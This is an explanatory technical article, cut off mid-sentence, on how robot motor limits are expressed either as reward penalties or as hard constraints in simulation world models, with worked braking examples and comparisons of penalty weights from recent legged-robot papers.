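# Actuator limits as reward penalties or as hard constraints in the world model

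## What can a motor not do, and where can a model say so?

An actuator is the part of a machine that turns a command into motion. In an electric robot, it consists of a motor, a gearbox and the electronics that supply the motor with current. A four-legged robot typically has twelve actuators, three per leg. Each is limited in how much torque (twisting force) it can apply to a joint, how fast it can turn the joint and how quickly it can change its output. All twelve also share a battery that can supply only a limited amount of power.

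Engineers often develop a robot's controller in simulation before testing it on the robot, and a simulation includes only the limits someone programmed into it. If nobody included the fact that a knee motor produces less torque at high speed, the simulated knee can produce full torque at every speed, and the controller may come to rely on torque that the real knee lacks.

An engineer can write such a limit, say 100 newtons, in three places, and it has a different effect in each. In the reward, the score that training is meant to raise, the limit becomes a penalty for working the motor hard. In the simulated physics, it stops any command from producing more than the motor can deliver. In a safety specification, a statement of what the machine must or must not do, it becomes a requirement that somebody checks the controller against.

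### Why motors run out

An electric motor makes torque by passing current through coils of wire in a magnetic field. Torque is proportional to current, as Northwestern University's *Brushed DC Motor Theory* explains, so a limit on current is also a limit on torque. The wire's resistance limits how much current a given voltage can push through it. Heat suggests a lower limit, because the coils heat up with the square of the current, so twice the torque produces four times the heat. Past a certain current, the motor's iron core also becomes harder to magnetize, and each extra ampere adds less torque than the one before. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, put the peak torque of their robot's motors at the point where this shortfall reaches 20%.

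A motor can produce less torque at high speed because its turning coils generate a voltage, the back-EMF, which opposes the supply and grows with speed. This leaves less voltage to push current through the coils, and at some top speed none remains and the torque is zero. The set of torque and speed pairs that a motor can reach is its torque-speed envelope. A common simplified version, which *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses for a jumping robot, allows full torque up to a cutoff speed and none at the top speed.

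Even a sloping envelope can overstate the torque available near top speed. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg four-legged robot that reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. At such speeds, the motor's own current induces a further voltage that uses up part of the supply, leaving less torque than the usual straight-line model predicts. When a motor slows a joint down, the back-EMF adds to the available voltage, so Shin and colleagues draw a wider envelope for deceleration than for acceleration.

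A motor also needs time to respond, because its coils resist sudden changes in current and its rotor has inertia. Datasheets list the time an unloaded motor takes to reach 63% of its top speed from rest. Commands also take time to arrive. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) timed the messages to the motors of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and delayed every simulated command by 5 milliseconds to match.

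The power supply also limits torque. According to *ZEST* (2026), which describes a method for teaching robots athletic skills, Spot adds up the mechanical power that all its actuators need and the electrical losses, then cuts selected torques to keep the total within bounds. The torque available at one knee therefore depends on what the other eleven joints are doing at that moment. Miller and colleagues left this limit out of their simulator, and they attribute the real legs' slower forward swing to that omission.

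### Cannot, should not, would rather not

Some of these limits hold regardless of the command. For example, once the back-EMF equals the supply voltage, the motor cannot produce more torque, even if the controller commands it.

The machine can exceed other limits, at the risk of damage. Shin and colleagues write that their peak torque is "not an absolute value" but a recommendation meant to keep the windings from burning out. Motor datasheets likewise list a maximum continuous torque, since a motor can carry larger currents for short periods. How long it can do so depends on how much heat accumulates. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) loaded a Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped, with 5 kg and walked it at 1 m/s under an ordinary learned controller. It shut down after 19 minutes, when a motor reached its threshold of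 about 86 °C. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested an older Unitree model, the A1, which lasted about 7 minutes with 3 kg on its back.

A heat limit is hard to write down because no single torque violates it. Ségas and colleagues estimate that an extra 10 watts of heat in a motor raises its temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds, though the motor would eventually settle about 20 degrees hotter. Impacts, by contrast, do their damage in an instant, and the load comes from outside the motor. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the shock of contact with the ground broke a gear in early tests of a one-legged hopping robot. Capping motor torque does not by itself limit that shock.

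Some quantities have no threshold, but people prefer to keep them low and trade them against speed or whatever else the robot is for. A robot that uses a little more energy per step, or moves a little less smoothly, still works.

Whether a motor "cannot" or "should not" exceed a limit depends on what one counts as part of the machine. The hopping robot's motor has a physical voltage limit and a current limit that its builders impose to prevent overheating. The copper could briefly carry more current, but if the drive electronics cap it, a controller that sends commands to those electronics cannot exceed either limit. The Go2's thermal shutdown works similarly, except that it does not restrict torque until the temperature reaches a threshold, and then it stops the robot.

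### How a robot learns in a simulator

A simulator is a program that computes what happens next, given a robot's current state and a command. A policy is the rule that chooses the command, often a neural network. In the Spot project of Miller and colleagues, the policy runs 50 times a second. It takes in the body's velocity and tilt, each joint's angle and speed, the requested walking speed and its own previous output, and returns a target angle for each of the twelve joints. A simple formula then converts the gap between target and actual angle into torque, much as a damped spring would.

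That formula does not account for the motor's limits. Spot's simulated spring has a stiffness of 60 newton-meters per radian, so a target two radians away from a resting joint calls for 120 newton-meters. Miller and colleagues estimated the knee's maximum torque at 97 newton-meters. Their simulator caps the torque, but a simulator without the cap would apply all 120 and compute the resulting motion.

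The reward is a number that scores what the robot does at each step. Spot's reward rises when the robot matches the requested speed and falls with joint torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes in the policy's output, among other things. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. It runs the policy in simulation, compares the rewards that followed different actions, and adjusts the network to make the better actions more likely. Tao and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once on a single graphics card. Training at that scale has many chances to find motions that the simulated physics allows and the reward favors, including some that no motor could produce.

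### Proof against a model

A policy that scores well in training is not necessarily safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs to establish whether a system is safe. It covers AI systems in general, with robots as one application, and its scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that produces an inspectable proof, called a certificate, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

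In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns the possible outcomes with their probabilities, or a set of such distributions if the modeler is unsure. A specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to a policy and a world model together, not to the policy alone, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. A physics simulator is a simple world model, usually with one outcome for each state and action.

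Dalrymple and colleagues count bounded reward functions as a special case of specifications, but rewards and specifications have different purposes. A reward, such as one for walking quickly and using little energy, measures how good a behavior is compared with others, and there may always be a better one. A specification, such as "never touch the wall", should be something a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. Specifications can also include requirements about the order of events, or about what would have happened otherwise, which reward functions typically cannot express.

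Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and the strength of a robot's brakes affects whether it touches the wall. In their example of a household robot, they list "robot constraints" under the world model, next to the layouts of homes. But they describe these as constraints that govern the robot's behavior to ensure safety and efficiency, which could equally mean rules of conduct or limits on motor strength. The two should be separated because a robot might break a rule of conduct, so a verifier should check that it does not, whereas a motor's strength determines which motions can occur.

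### The limit in symbols

Control engineers write the behavior of a machine as

x' = f(x, u).

Here x is the state (for example, positions and speeds), u is the control (a torque or a force), and x' is the rate at which the state changes. The function f is the world model, which takes x and u and returns x'.

To write a limit into the reward, one leaves f alone and changes the score. If r is the reward for the task at each moment, the optimizer now maximizes the total of

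r − λc(u),

where c(u) is a cost that grows with the control and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much that cost counts against the task. A common choice for c(u) is the square of the torque, which charges for all effort, large or small. Another is to charge only for the excess above a threshold. *OmniXtreme* (2026), on acrobatic humanoid robots, penalizes braking power in this way. Under either choice, f still accepts any u at all. Ask it what a torque ten times too large would do, and it returns an answer.

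To write the limit into the model, one restricts the control:

x' = f(x, u), with u in U(x).

U(x) is the set of controls available in state x. It depends on the state because the torque a motor can deliver depends on its speed. A joint at rest has a wide range of available torques, but the torque available in the direction of motion falls to zero as the joint nears top speed. A University of New Mexico exercise in optimal control gives a simpler example, a vehicle whose driving force and braking force must each lie between zero and a fixed maximum. In a simulator, programmers usually enforce such limits by saturation, also called clipping. The policy may output any number, but before computing the motion, the program replaces any torque beyond the limit with the nearest one the motor can deliver.

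The penalty changes how the trajectories that f permits are ranked by score. A motion that needs an impossible torque may fall far down the ranking, by an amount that depends on λ, but it is still permitted. The restriction removes that motion, whatever its score would have been.

A designer can enforce some limits as hard constraints and others as penalties. Castroviejo-Fernandez and Leung (2026), in *Relaxed barrier function based model predictive control with hard input constraints*, study controllers that repeatedly re-plan a short way ahead. They impose hard constraints on the inputs and turn the state limits into penalty terms in the objective, which lets the controller find a plan from any starting state. *OmniXtreme* clips torque to the envelope and also penalizes braking power. Tao and colleagues built the envelope into the physics and kept penalties for joint power and abrupt changes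 of command.

### A cart and a wall

A small example makes the difference easy to compute. A 40 kg cart rolls toward a wall at 4 m/s, and its brakes deliver at most 100 N. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and its control is the braking force u. Leaving out drag and assuming that the brakes act at once, the dynamics are

d' = −v and v' = −u/40.

When the brake limit is a reward penalty, hard braking lowers the reward by λc(u), but the model's equations still allow a force of 1,000 N as well as one of 100 N. A model constraint restricts the force to 0 ≤ u ≤ 100 N.

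With the brakes fully on, the cart slows by 100/40 = 2.5 m/s every second and stops after 1.6 seconds. Its average speed is 2 m/s, so it covers 3.2 m. In general, the stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed when braking begins and a is the greatest deceleration. *Time-optimal control* uses the same distance in its rule for bringing a moving mass to rest at a target as fast as possible. For a mass and a maximum force of one unit each, the controller switches to full opposing force when the distance left equals v²/2.

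No pattern of braking can stop the cart in less than 3.2 m. The cart starts with ½ × 40 × 4² = 320 joules of kinetic energy, and brakes that push with at most 100 N remove at most 100 joules per meter.

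## What do torque, energy and action-rate penalties do to a learned policy?

A penalty on braking force favors braking the cart early and gently. Rewards for legged robots often contain ten or more such penalties, most of which use a few standard formulas. In these formulas, τ is the joint torques, q̇ and q̈ are the joint speeds and accelerations, and a_t is the policy's output at control step t. ‖τ‖² is the sum of the squared torques over all joints. Each term has a negative weight.

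### Torque and power

The squared torque, ‖τ‖², is a proxy for heat in the coils, which also grows with the square of the torque. Squaring also favors spreading a load, so two knees at 30 newton-meters (Nm) each incur half the penalty of one knee at 60. But the term does not depend on speed, so the penalty for 60 Nm is the same whether the knee is barely moving, when the motor can deliver that torque, or near top speed, when it cannot. The sum also doesn't show which joint is close to its limit. Twelve joints at 20 Nm each give 4,800, and a single joint at 69 Nm gives about the same when the other eleven apply no torque.

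Joint power, |τ·q̇|, is torque times speed, and penalizing it approximates a penalty on battery drain. The penalty is zero for a robot that crouches motionless under a heavy load, even though its motors heat up. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026), on a robot for indoor firefighting, pairs joint power with squared torque, which it labels "stationary power". Its power term keeps the sign, so the policy receives a small bonus when a motor brakes, because the torque then opposes the motion. Taking the absolute value, as Tao and colleagues do, removes the bonus, provided the code does this for each joint before summing.

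### Changes in the command

The action-rate term is ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖², the squared change in the policy's output from one step to the next. It is a proxy for shaking and for the motor's limited speed of response. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists faster wear, danger to the hardware and higher energy use as harms of oscillating commands. But the term ignores the size of a command, so a policy that jumps to an extreme target and stays there is penalized only for the jump.

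A second-difference term, ‖a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}‖², penalizes changes in the action's rate of change. The action-rate penalty is 1 per step both for a command that climbs steadily through 0, 1, 2, 3 and for one that flips between 0 and 1. The second-difference penalty is 0 for the steady climb and 4 per step for the flipping, so it distinguishes a fast leg swing from chatter, though the swing may still need more torque than the motor can produce.

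The joint acceleration term, ‖q̈‖², measures the resulting motion and is a proxy for jerky movement and the loads it puts on gears. A shove or a hard landing also raises it, regardless of what the motors are doing. A joint that pushes against an immovable obstacle has no acceleration, even at full torque.

The effect of a torque penalty also depends on where the code measures the torque. Shin and colleagues, who built the 45 kg quadruped Hound at KAIST in South Korea, clip each simulated torque to what the motor can deliver and apply the penalty to the clipped value. A command for twice the available torque therefore receives the same torque penalty as a command for exactly the available torque. The smoothness terms penalize part of the excess, because the policy has to change its output abruptly to command that much torque.

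### Charges that begin near a limit

Other penalties are zero until a joint nears its rated limit. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8 m humanoid to sprint, with leg motors that peak at 330 Nm. One penalty starts at 90% of the torque limit (297 Nm if the limit is the 330 Nm peak), another at 80% for the hip joints that swing the legs, and a third at 90% of the speed limit. These terms resemble the hardware's limits more closely than squared torque does, but they treat torque and speed separately, so a motor can stay under both thresholds and still be outside its torque-speed envelope. At the highest speed tested on hardware, the hip and knee joints ran at about 99% of their torque limits despite the penalties.

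The penalty can also be a fixed amount. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, in Nvidia's Isaac simulator. Their early policies hit the joints' position limits for a single time step, which was too brief to matter much in a total over thousands of steps. They responded by adding a penalty of 100 for every joint at or beyond its limit, compared with a reward of 5 for perfectly tracking forward and sideways speed. A fixed penalty makes a brief violation matter more, but it is the same whether a joint exceeds its limit slightly or by a lot.

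### How much of the reward is torque?

*Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that controls 21 joints of the Booster T1 humanoid robot. The reward gives up to 3.0 per step for each of three tracking terms (forward speed, sideways speed and turning), so perfect tracking earns 9.0 per step. The weight on squared torque is −0.0001.

A knee at its 60 Nm torque limit incurs a penalty of 60² × 0.0001 = 0.36 per step, or 4% of the tracking reward. With both knees, all the hip joints and the waist at their limits, the squared torques add up to 14,375 and the penalty is 1.44, or about 16%.

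Now suppose the simulator had no torque limit and the policy used 120 Nm at one knee, twice what the motor can deliver. The penalty for that step is also 1.44. But each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so averaged over a full second the penalty is only 0.029 per step, or 0.3% of the tracking reward. If the impossible torque improves tracking by more than that over the second, it increases the policy's total reward. A larger weight would increase the penalty on this torque, but also on every torque the motor can deliver. Chen and colleagues used torque limits in the simulator as well as the penalty.

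### Why the weights do not compare

The 2026 reward tables for four robots look similar enough to invite comparison:

| Robot | Torque or power | Action rate | Joint acceleration | Largest velocity-tracking weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackPanther2 (quadruped) | power: −10⁻⁶ | −0.01 | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷, later −1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 |
| Humanoid sprinter | squared power: −5 × 10⁻³ | −0.1 | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 |
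| Booster T1 (humanoid) | power: −10⁻³; squared torque: −10⁻⁴ | −0.1 | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 |
| Unitree Go1 (quadruped) | torque, not squared: −5 × 10⁻⁴ | not squared: −1.5 | not squared: −2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 |

The Go1's acceleration penalty has a weight 800 times Booster T1's, but it multiplies the magnitude of the acceleration, while Booster T1's multiplies the square. The two penalties are therefore equal at 800 rad/s², and at 100 rad/s² the Go1's is eight times as large.

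A penalty's units can be ambiguous even when its formula is clear. If the sprinter's squared power were in watts, a motor delivering 1 kilowatt would incur a penalty of 5,000 per step, hundreds of times the reward the robot could get for tracking its commands. The code presumably scales the power first, in which case the printed weight means little without the scale.

The effect of a penalty weight also depends on the size of the whole reward. Booster T1's action-rate weight is ten times BlackPanther2's, but perfect tracking earns Booster T1 9.0 per step and BlackPanther2 only 1.5. Relative to the tracking reward, Booster T1's weight is only 1.7 times as large.

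In training, all four policies act 50 times a second, while Hound's acts 100 times a second. Comparing Hound's policy with Booster T1's shows how several of these differences combine. Hound's tracking rewards add up to 9.0, and its action-rate weight is −2.5. That weight is 25 times Booster T1's −0.1, but the two penalties apply to different quantities. Hound's applies to target angles in radians, while Booster T1's applies to the raw network output, which the controller multiplies by 0.25 to get an angle. Booster T1's weight is therefore −1.6 per squared radian. Hound's policy also updates twice as often, so a smoothly moving target travels half as far between steps, which cuts the squared change to a quarter. For a smooth leg swing, Hound's penalty per step is about 40% of Booster T1's.

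The number of joints also affects the size of the penalty, since most of these terms are sums over the joints. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains policies for robots of many shapes, averages the joint terms instead to keep the reward on a consistent scale. For a robot with twelve joints, its torque weight of 0.0004 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.000033 on the sum.

Some of the agreement in the table may also come from habit. The acceleration weight of −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ appears for BlackPanther2, the sprinter and Booster T1, which have little in common mechanically. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses it, with the same −0.1 for action rate. Separate teams probably inherited these numbers from shared code or earlier papers rather than deriving them from their different motors.

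### What penalties do well

Penalties are easy to add because the simulator already computes the torques, and the action-rate term needs only the previous output. They also work with any algorithm that maximizes a reward, because they change only the reward's value. Modeling the motors, by contrast, requires measurements. Chen and colleagues measured torque-speed curves for Booster T1's actuators, and Dowdy and Chagas Vaz recorded joint data from a walking Go1 to train a network that predicts its motors' torque.

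Smoothness penalties can also change how the physical robot behaves. When Shin and colleagues trained a policy without the smoothness terms, Hound vibrated on hardware. They give no measurements of the vibration, but the finding fits the terms' purpose. A simulator that clips torque to the torque-speed envelope still lets a policy flip between two torques that the motor can deliver, which smoothness terms discourage. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz report that their Go1 performed better at high commanded speeds with heavier smoothness weights than other projects use.

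Penalties can determine whether a policy learns the task. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, trained a simulated ANYmal, a quadruped of about 50 kg, to cross an obstacle course, then removed reward terms one at a time. With the full reward, the policy finished the course in roughly 90% of attempts. Without the torque penalty, it finished in about 1%, and its average squared torque rose from around 15,000 to 31,588. Without the action-rate penalty, it finished in 0.2%. The tests were all in simulation, so broken hardware cannot explain the failures. The penalties seem to guide training toward gaits that work. Training in these comparisons ran for only a quarter of the full length, though, so some of the policies might have recovered with more time.

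A penalty with a very small weight can have little effect. In the same experiment, removing the penalty on changes in torque, whose coefficient was a million times smaller than the action-rate coefficient, left the completion rate at 89%.

### An energy term with physical units

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, replaced most of the usual list with one term in watts. Working at ETH Zurich, they estimate the power a robot uses as

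P_total = P_el + P_mech + P_pot.

The last part, P_pot, is the rate at which the robot's parts gain gravitational energy as they rise. P_mech is torque times speed. When the total is negative because the motors are braking, the formula credits only the share that the electronics can recover, which is 30% for two of their robots and nothing for ANYmal. P_el is the heat in the windings, the sum over all joints of

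τ² R / (r² k²),

where R is the resistance of the coils, r the gear ratio and k the motor's torque per ampere.

This is also squared torque, but with a weight that comes from the motor, whereas a plain ‖τ‖² penalty weights all joints and postures equally. In the published figures for two of their robots, each squared newton-meter produces about 0.1 watts of heat at the hip of Tytan, a 52 kg quadruped, and between 1.2 and 5.9 watts at the joints of Minimal, which weighs 4.2 kg. Tytan's knee has a lever whose gear ratio varies from 0.8 to 9 as the leg bends, so the same knee torque can produce more than 100 times as much heat in one posture as in another.

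A penalty in physical units still needs tuning. Bjelonic and colleagues had to choose how heavily to weight each watt relative to tracking, and they set that weight eight times higher for Minimal than for the two larger robots.

On a running track, ANYmal's cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) was 1.27, compared with 1.86 for an earlier controller. The energy penalty does not account for all of the reduction, because the newer test also used a later version of the robot and a policy trained in a more accurate simulator. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute much of the saving to straighter knees, which the better simulator made possible. A penalty on total power also does not represent a limit on current. The battery's 32-ampere limit held the real ANYmal to about 3 m/s, while the simulated robot had reached 4 m/s.

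### When the penalties outweigh the task

As a robot runs faster, its torque and joint speed rise, and so do the penalties on them, but the reward for tracking the commanded speed has a maximum. Shin and colleagues found that as the robot Hound went faster in training, it followed the commanded speed less and less.

Their published weights show how this can happen. Hound's tracking reward is 6 × exp(−e²) per step, where e is the speed error in m/s. If the command is 6.5 m/s and the robot runs at 3.5 m/s, the error is 3 and the tracking reward is almost zero. Speeding up to 4 m/s raises it by only 0.011, because the exponential is nearly flat so far from the target. The weight on squared joint speed is −0.0003. If the squared joint speeds add up to 400 at 3.5 m/s and grow with the square of running speed, the same change adds 0.037 to the joint-speed penalty, so going faster lowers the reward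 even before the torque penalty is counted.

Tao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which small tracking weights produce policies that avoid penalties by standing still. This reduces the load on the motors, but the robot doesn't perform its task.

Large energy penalties early in training can prevent a policy from discovering a gait, so Bjelonic and colleagues phase the penalty in, typically reaching half strength after 500 training iterations. Ahn and colleagues also start their smoothness penalty near zero and increase it steadily, but they add it to the loss that the training algorithm minimizes, not to the reward. They cite earlier work in which action-change penalties in the reward increased oscillation when task rewards were sparse. On a simulated four-legged walker trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, their method cut a measure of rapid oscillation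 from 1.46 to 0.13 and doubled the task score. The baseline policy had no added smoothing, so this comparison does not show how much better the method is than an ordinary reward penalty.

Penalties grow with speed even when their weights follow a schedule over training, so engineers also adjust the balance at high speed. Bjelonic and colleagues divided the energy term by one plus the square of the commanded speed, so a watt at 3 m/s is penalized a tenth as much as a watt at a standstill. Shin and colleagues gradually raised the tracking weights during training to keep Hound following fast commands. Both changes weaken the penalty on effort relative to the reward for tracking speed when the motors are closest to their limits.

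## Can any penalty weight, or constrained training, make a policy keep to a limit?

The 40 kg cart, rolling at 4 m/s with brakes that deliver at most 100 N, needs at least 3.2 m to stop. The wall is 4 m away, so the cart can stop before hitting it. If the model leaves out the brake limit, whether an optimizer finds a stop that the brakes can perform depends on the penalty weight.

### The cart and a wall 4 m away

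Let a be the cart's deceleration and T the time it takes to stop. The optimizer minimizes

T + λ∫a² dt

over all ways of stopping before the wall. The force is 40a, so this is a squared-force penalty in other units, and staying within 100 N means keeping a at or below 2.5 m/s².

At a braking rate of a, losing 1 m/s of speed takes 1/a seconds and adds λa² × 1/a = λa to the penalty. The sum of time and penalty, 1/a + λa, is smallest when a = 1/√λ, whatever the speed, so the best plan brakes at that constant rate and stops in v²/2a = 8√λ meters. At λ = 0.01, this means braking at 10 m/s², which takes 400 N. The force falls to the 100 N limit at λ = 0.16, and with any smaller weight the plan exceeds the limit throughout the stop.

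Above λ = 0.25, the constant-rate plan needs more than 4 m and would hit the wall. The optimizer now has to economize on distance as well, which is equivalent to paying a price μ for each meter traveled. A second at speed v then costs 1 + μv instead of 1, and the best deceleration becomes √((1 + μv)/λ). This is highest at the start, when the cart is fastest, and it falls in a straight line over time to a₁ = 1/√λ at the moment the cart stops. If a₀ is the deceleration at the start, losing 4 m/s over 4 m requires

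(a₀ + a₁)T/2 = 4 and (a₀ + 2a₁)T²/6 = 4.

Setting a₀ to the limit of 2.5 and eliminating T leaves 3a₁² − a₁ − 1.25 = 0. The positive solution is a₁ = 5/6, so λ = 1/a₁² = 1.44, and the stop takes 2.4 seconds.

When λ is above 1.44, the plan exceeds 100 N at the start, and raising the weight further makes the excess larger. A heavy penalty on squared force favors taking longer to stop, and the cart can only take longer over 4 m if it loses much of its speed early. As λ grows without bound, a₁ goes to zero, T goes to 3 seconds and a₀ goes to 8/3 m/s², which requires 107 N. If the real brakes followed that plan but delivered at most 100 N, the cart would reach the wall at about 0.19 m/s unless a controller corrected the error.

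So a weight between 0.16 and 1.44 works for a wall at 4 m. The range depends on the distance:

| Distance to the wall | Weights that keep the plan within 100 N |
|---|---|
| 2.5 m | none |
| 3.2 m | 0.16 only |
| 3.5 m | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| 4 m | 0.16 to 1.44 |
| 4.2 m | 0.16 to 7.84 |
| 4.27 m or more | 0.16 and above |

The upper edge disappears because the starting force under a very large weight falls as the wall gets farther away. For a wall d meters away, a₀ approaches 32/(3d), which is at most 2.5 once d reaches 4.27 m. Below 3.2 m no weight works, because stopping in time would exceed the brake limit. The optimizer still returns a plan, and for a wall at 2.5 m that plan stops in time under every weight but uses at least 128 N.

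The lower edge is (40/100)², so computing it requires the cart's mass and the brake limit, the same two numbers a model constraint needs. The edge also changes with the load. With 10 kg of cargo, the brakes can slow the cart by only 2 m/s each second, so the cart needs the full 4 m to stop, and the only weight that works is 0.25.

### When a weighted sum finds the constrained optimum

At λ = 0.16 the penalized plan is exactly the fastest stop that the brakes allow. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how to impose requirements on neural networks, set out when this happens in general. Suppose the task is to minimize f(x) while keeping g(x) at or below a level ε. If f and g are both convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips, a solution of this problem also minimizes the weighted sum

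f(x) + λg(x),

provided that λ is the problem's Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable f would improve if someone relaxed ε slightly. It is rarely known in advance, since it depends on the solution. Other points may also minimize the same sum, unless f curves upward everywhere.

Without convexity, there may be no such weight. In the counterexample that Ramirez and colleagues use, x lies between 0 and π/2, and the task is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. Cosine falls and sine rises as x grows, so the solution is the largest x the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, that is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87.

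A penalty turns this into minimizing cos x + c sin x. For any c, this function is concave over the interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the limit is exceeded by the largest amount. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 and the task cost is highest. At c = 1 the two ends tie. The Lagrange multiplier for ε = 0.5 is 0.58, which is below 1, so using it as the weight gives π/2.

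An engineer tuning the penalty weight c would see the solution jump directly from one extreme to the other. A weighted sum can reach only trade-offs on the boundary of the convex hull of what is achievable, and in this example the best solution within the limit lies off that boundary. Checking whether a real problem has the same difficulty at its limit would require solving the constrained problem first. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, so there is no guarantee that a suitable weight exists for a walking policy.

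### Charging only for the excess

If the designer charges only for force above 100 N, the shape of the charge matters.

Suppose the charge is the square of the excess, ρ(a − 2.5)² per second whenever a is above 2.5. Repeating the calculation for a wall at 4 m gives a constant deceleration of

a = √(6.25 + 1/ρ).

This is above 2.5 for every finite ρ. A weight of 1 gives 108 N, a weight of 10 gives 100.8 N, and a weight of 100 gives 100.08 N. Just above the limit, the squared excess is almost zero, but braking slightly harder saves a noticeable amount of time, so a small violation always increases the total reward.

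Now suppose the penalty is proportional to the excess, κ(a − 2.5) per second. Each meter per second of speed lost then adds κ + (1 − 2.5κ)/a to the objective being minimized. When κ is above 0.4, this amount rises with a, so the best plan brakes at exactly 2.5 m/s², and larger weights give the same plan. When κ is below 0.4, braking harder always lowers the amount, however large a already is. This penalty has a kink at the limit, so even the smallest excess adds a proportional amount.

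Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) give the general version for reinforcement learning in *CSPO*. Smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, while certain nonsmooth ones match it at a finite weight, under further conditions. P3O, one method they review, uses a kinked penalty whose weight must be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier, which is also unknown before training. Setting the weight very high to be safe also multiplies the noise in the estimates that training relies on.

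The kinked penalty also solves the sine example, but for ε = 0.5 it needs a weight above 1.73, three times the multiplier, because the objective is so much better at π/2. P3O's condition therefore does not hold for every nonconvex problem.

A designer can make a smooth penalty work by starting it below the limit, as the humanoid sprinter's designers did at 90% of the torque limit. If the squared penalty on the cart begins at 95 N, any weight above 1.64 keeps the plan within 100 N. Neither penalty shape helps when the wall is 2.5 m away, because the modeled cart cannot stop in time within the limit, so the optimizer exceeds the limit and incurs the penalty.

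### Limits on averages and limits at every instant

Some limits, such as those on heat, apply to a total or an average. Suppose a robot has two gaits. Running earns 10 points per minute and uses 40 units of torque on average, while walking earns 4 points and uses 20 units. If the long-run average torque must not exceed 30, the best policy runs half the time and walks half the time, earning 7 points per minute. With a penalty weight λ, running scores 10 − 40λ and walking scores 4 − 20λ. Below λ = 0.3 the robot always runs and breaks the limit, and above 0.3 it always walks and earns 4. At exactly 0.3, both gaits and every mixture of them score the same, so the penalty does not favor the half-and-half policy.

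*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen, using a problem with three locations. From the center, an agent must move to one of two outposts. At an outpost, it can stay or return to the center. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and as much of the rest as possible at the center. It can do this by flipping a coin at every step to choose between its two options, which makes it spend a third of its time in each place.

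Giving the center a reward of 1 and the outposts rewards of λ₁ and λ₂ does not produce that policy. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the center, the most that the rules allow, but has no incentive to divide the rest evenly between the outposts. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent moves to that outpost and stays there. If both equal 1, all policies score the same. In this class of problems, the best weighted score equals the best constrained score at the right weights, a property called zero duality gap. The optimal constrained policy therefore maximizes the weighted reward at those weights, but here both weights are 1, so every other policy does too.

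A limit on an average allows large violations at particular moments. Under a very large penalty weight, the cart brakes with an average force of 53 N over three seconds, so it would meet a 60 N limit on average force even though it starts at 107 N. That may be acceptable if the concern is heat, but the average is irrelevant if the brake cannot deliver more than 100 N.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, compare several ways to limit the cost that builds up over an episode. The limit can apply to the expected cost, the probability of exceeding a budget, the expected size of the overrun, or the cost of every single episode. Their method adds the running total to the policy's input and penalizes the policy only in episodes that exceed the budget. A large enough finite weight guarantees that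 the solution meets a limit on the expected cost or on the probability of an overrun. For the limit on every episode, their theorem sets the weight to infinity.

A torque limit that must hold at every instant belongs with the strictest of these. To write it as a total, one can count the control steps on which any joint exceeds its limit and set the budget for that count to zero in every run. Most of the training methods below set a small positive budget instead.

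### Letting training choose the weight

Constrained training takes the limit itself as an input and adjusts the weight. The most common form is the Lagrangian method. After each round of training, it measures the cost C, compares it with the limit d, and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The weight λ rises while the policy is over the limit d and falls while it is under. The step size η sets how quickly λ changes. The engineer now specifies d, which has physical units, and the algorithm adjusts λ.

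In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) applied an early version to motor torque. They trained six simulated bodies to move forward while keeping average torque below 25%, presumably of the maximum, and compared the learned penalty weight with fixed weights. Each cell below gives average torque, then task reward.

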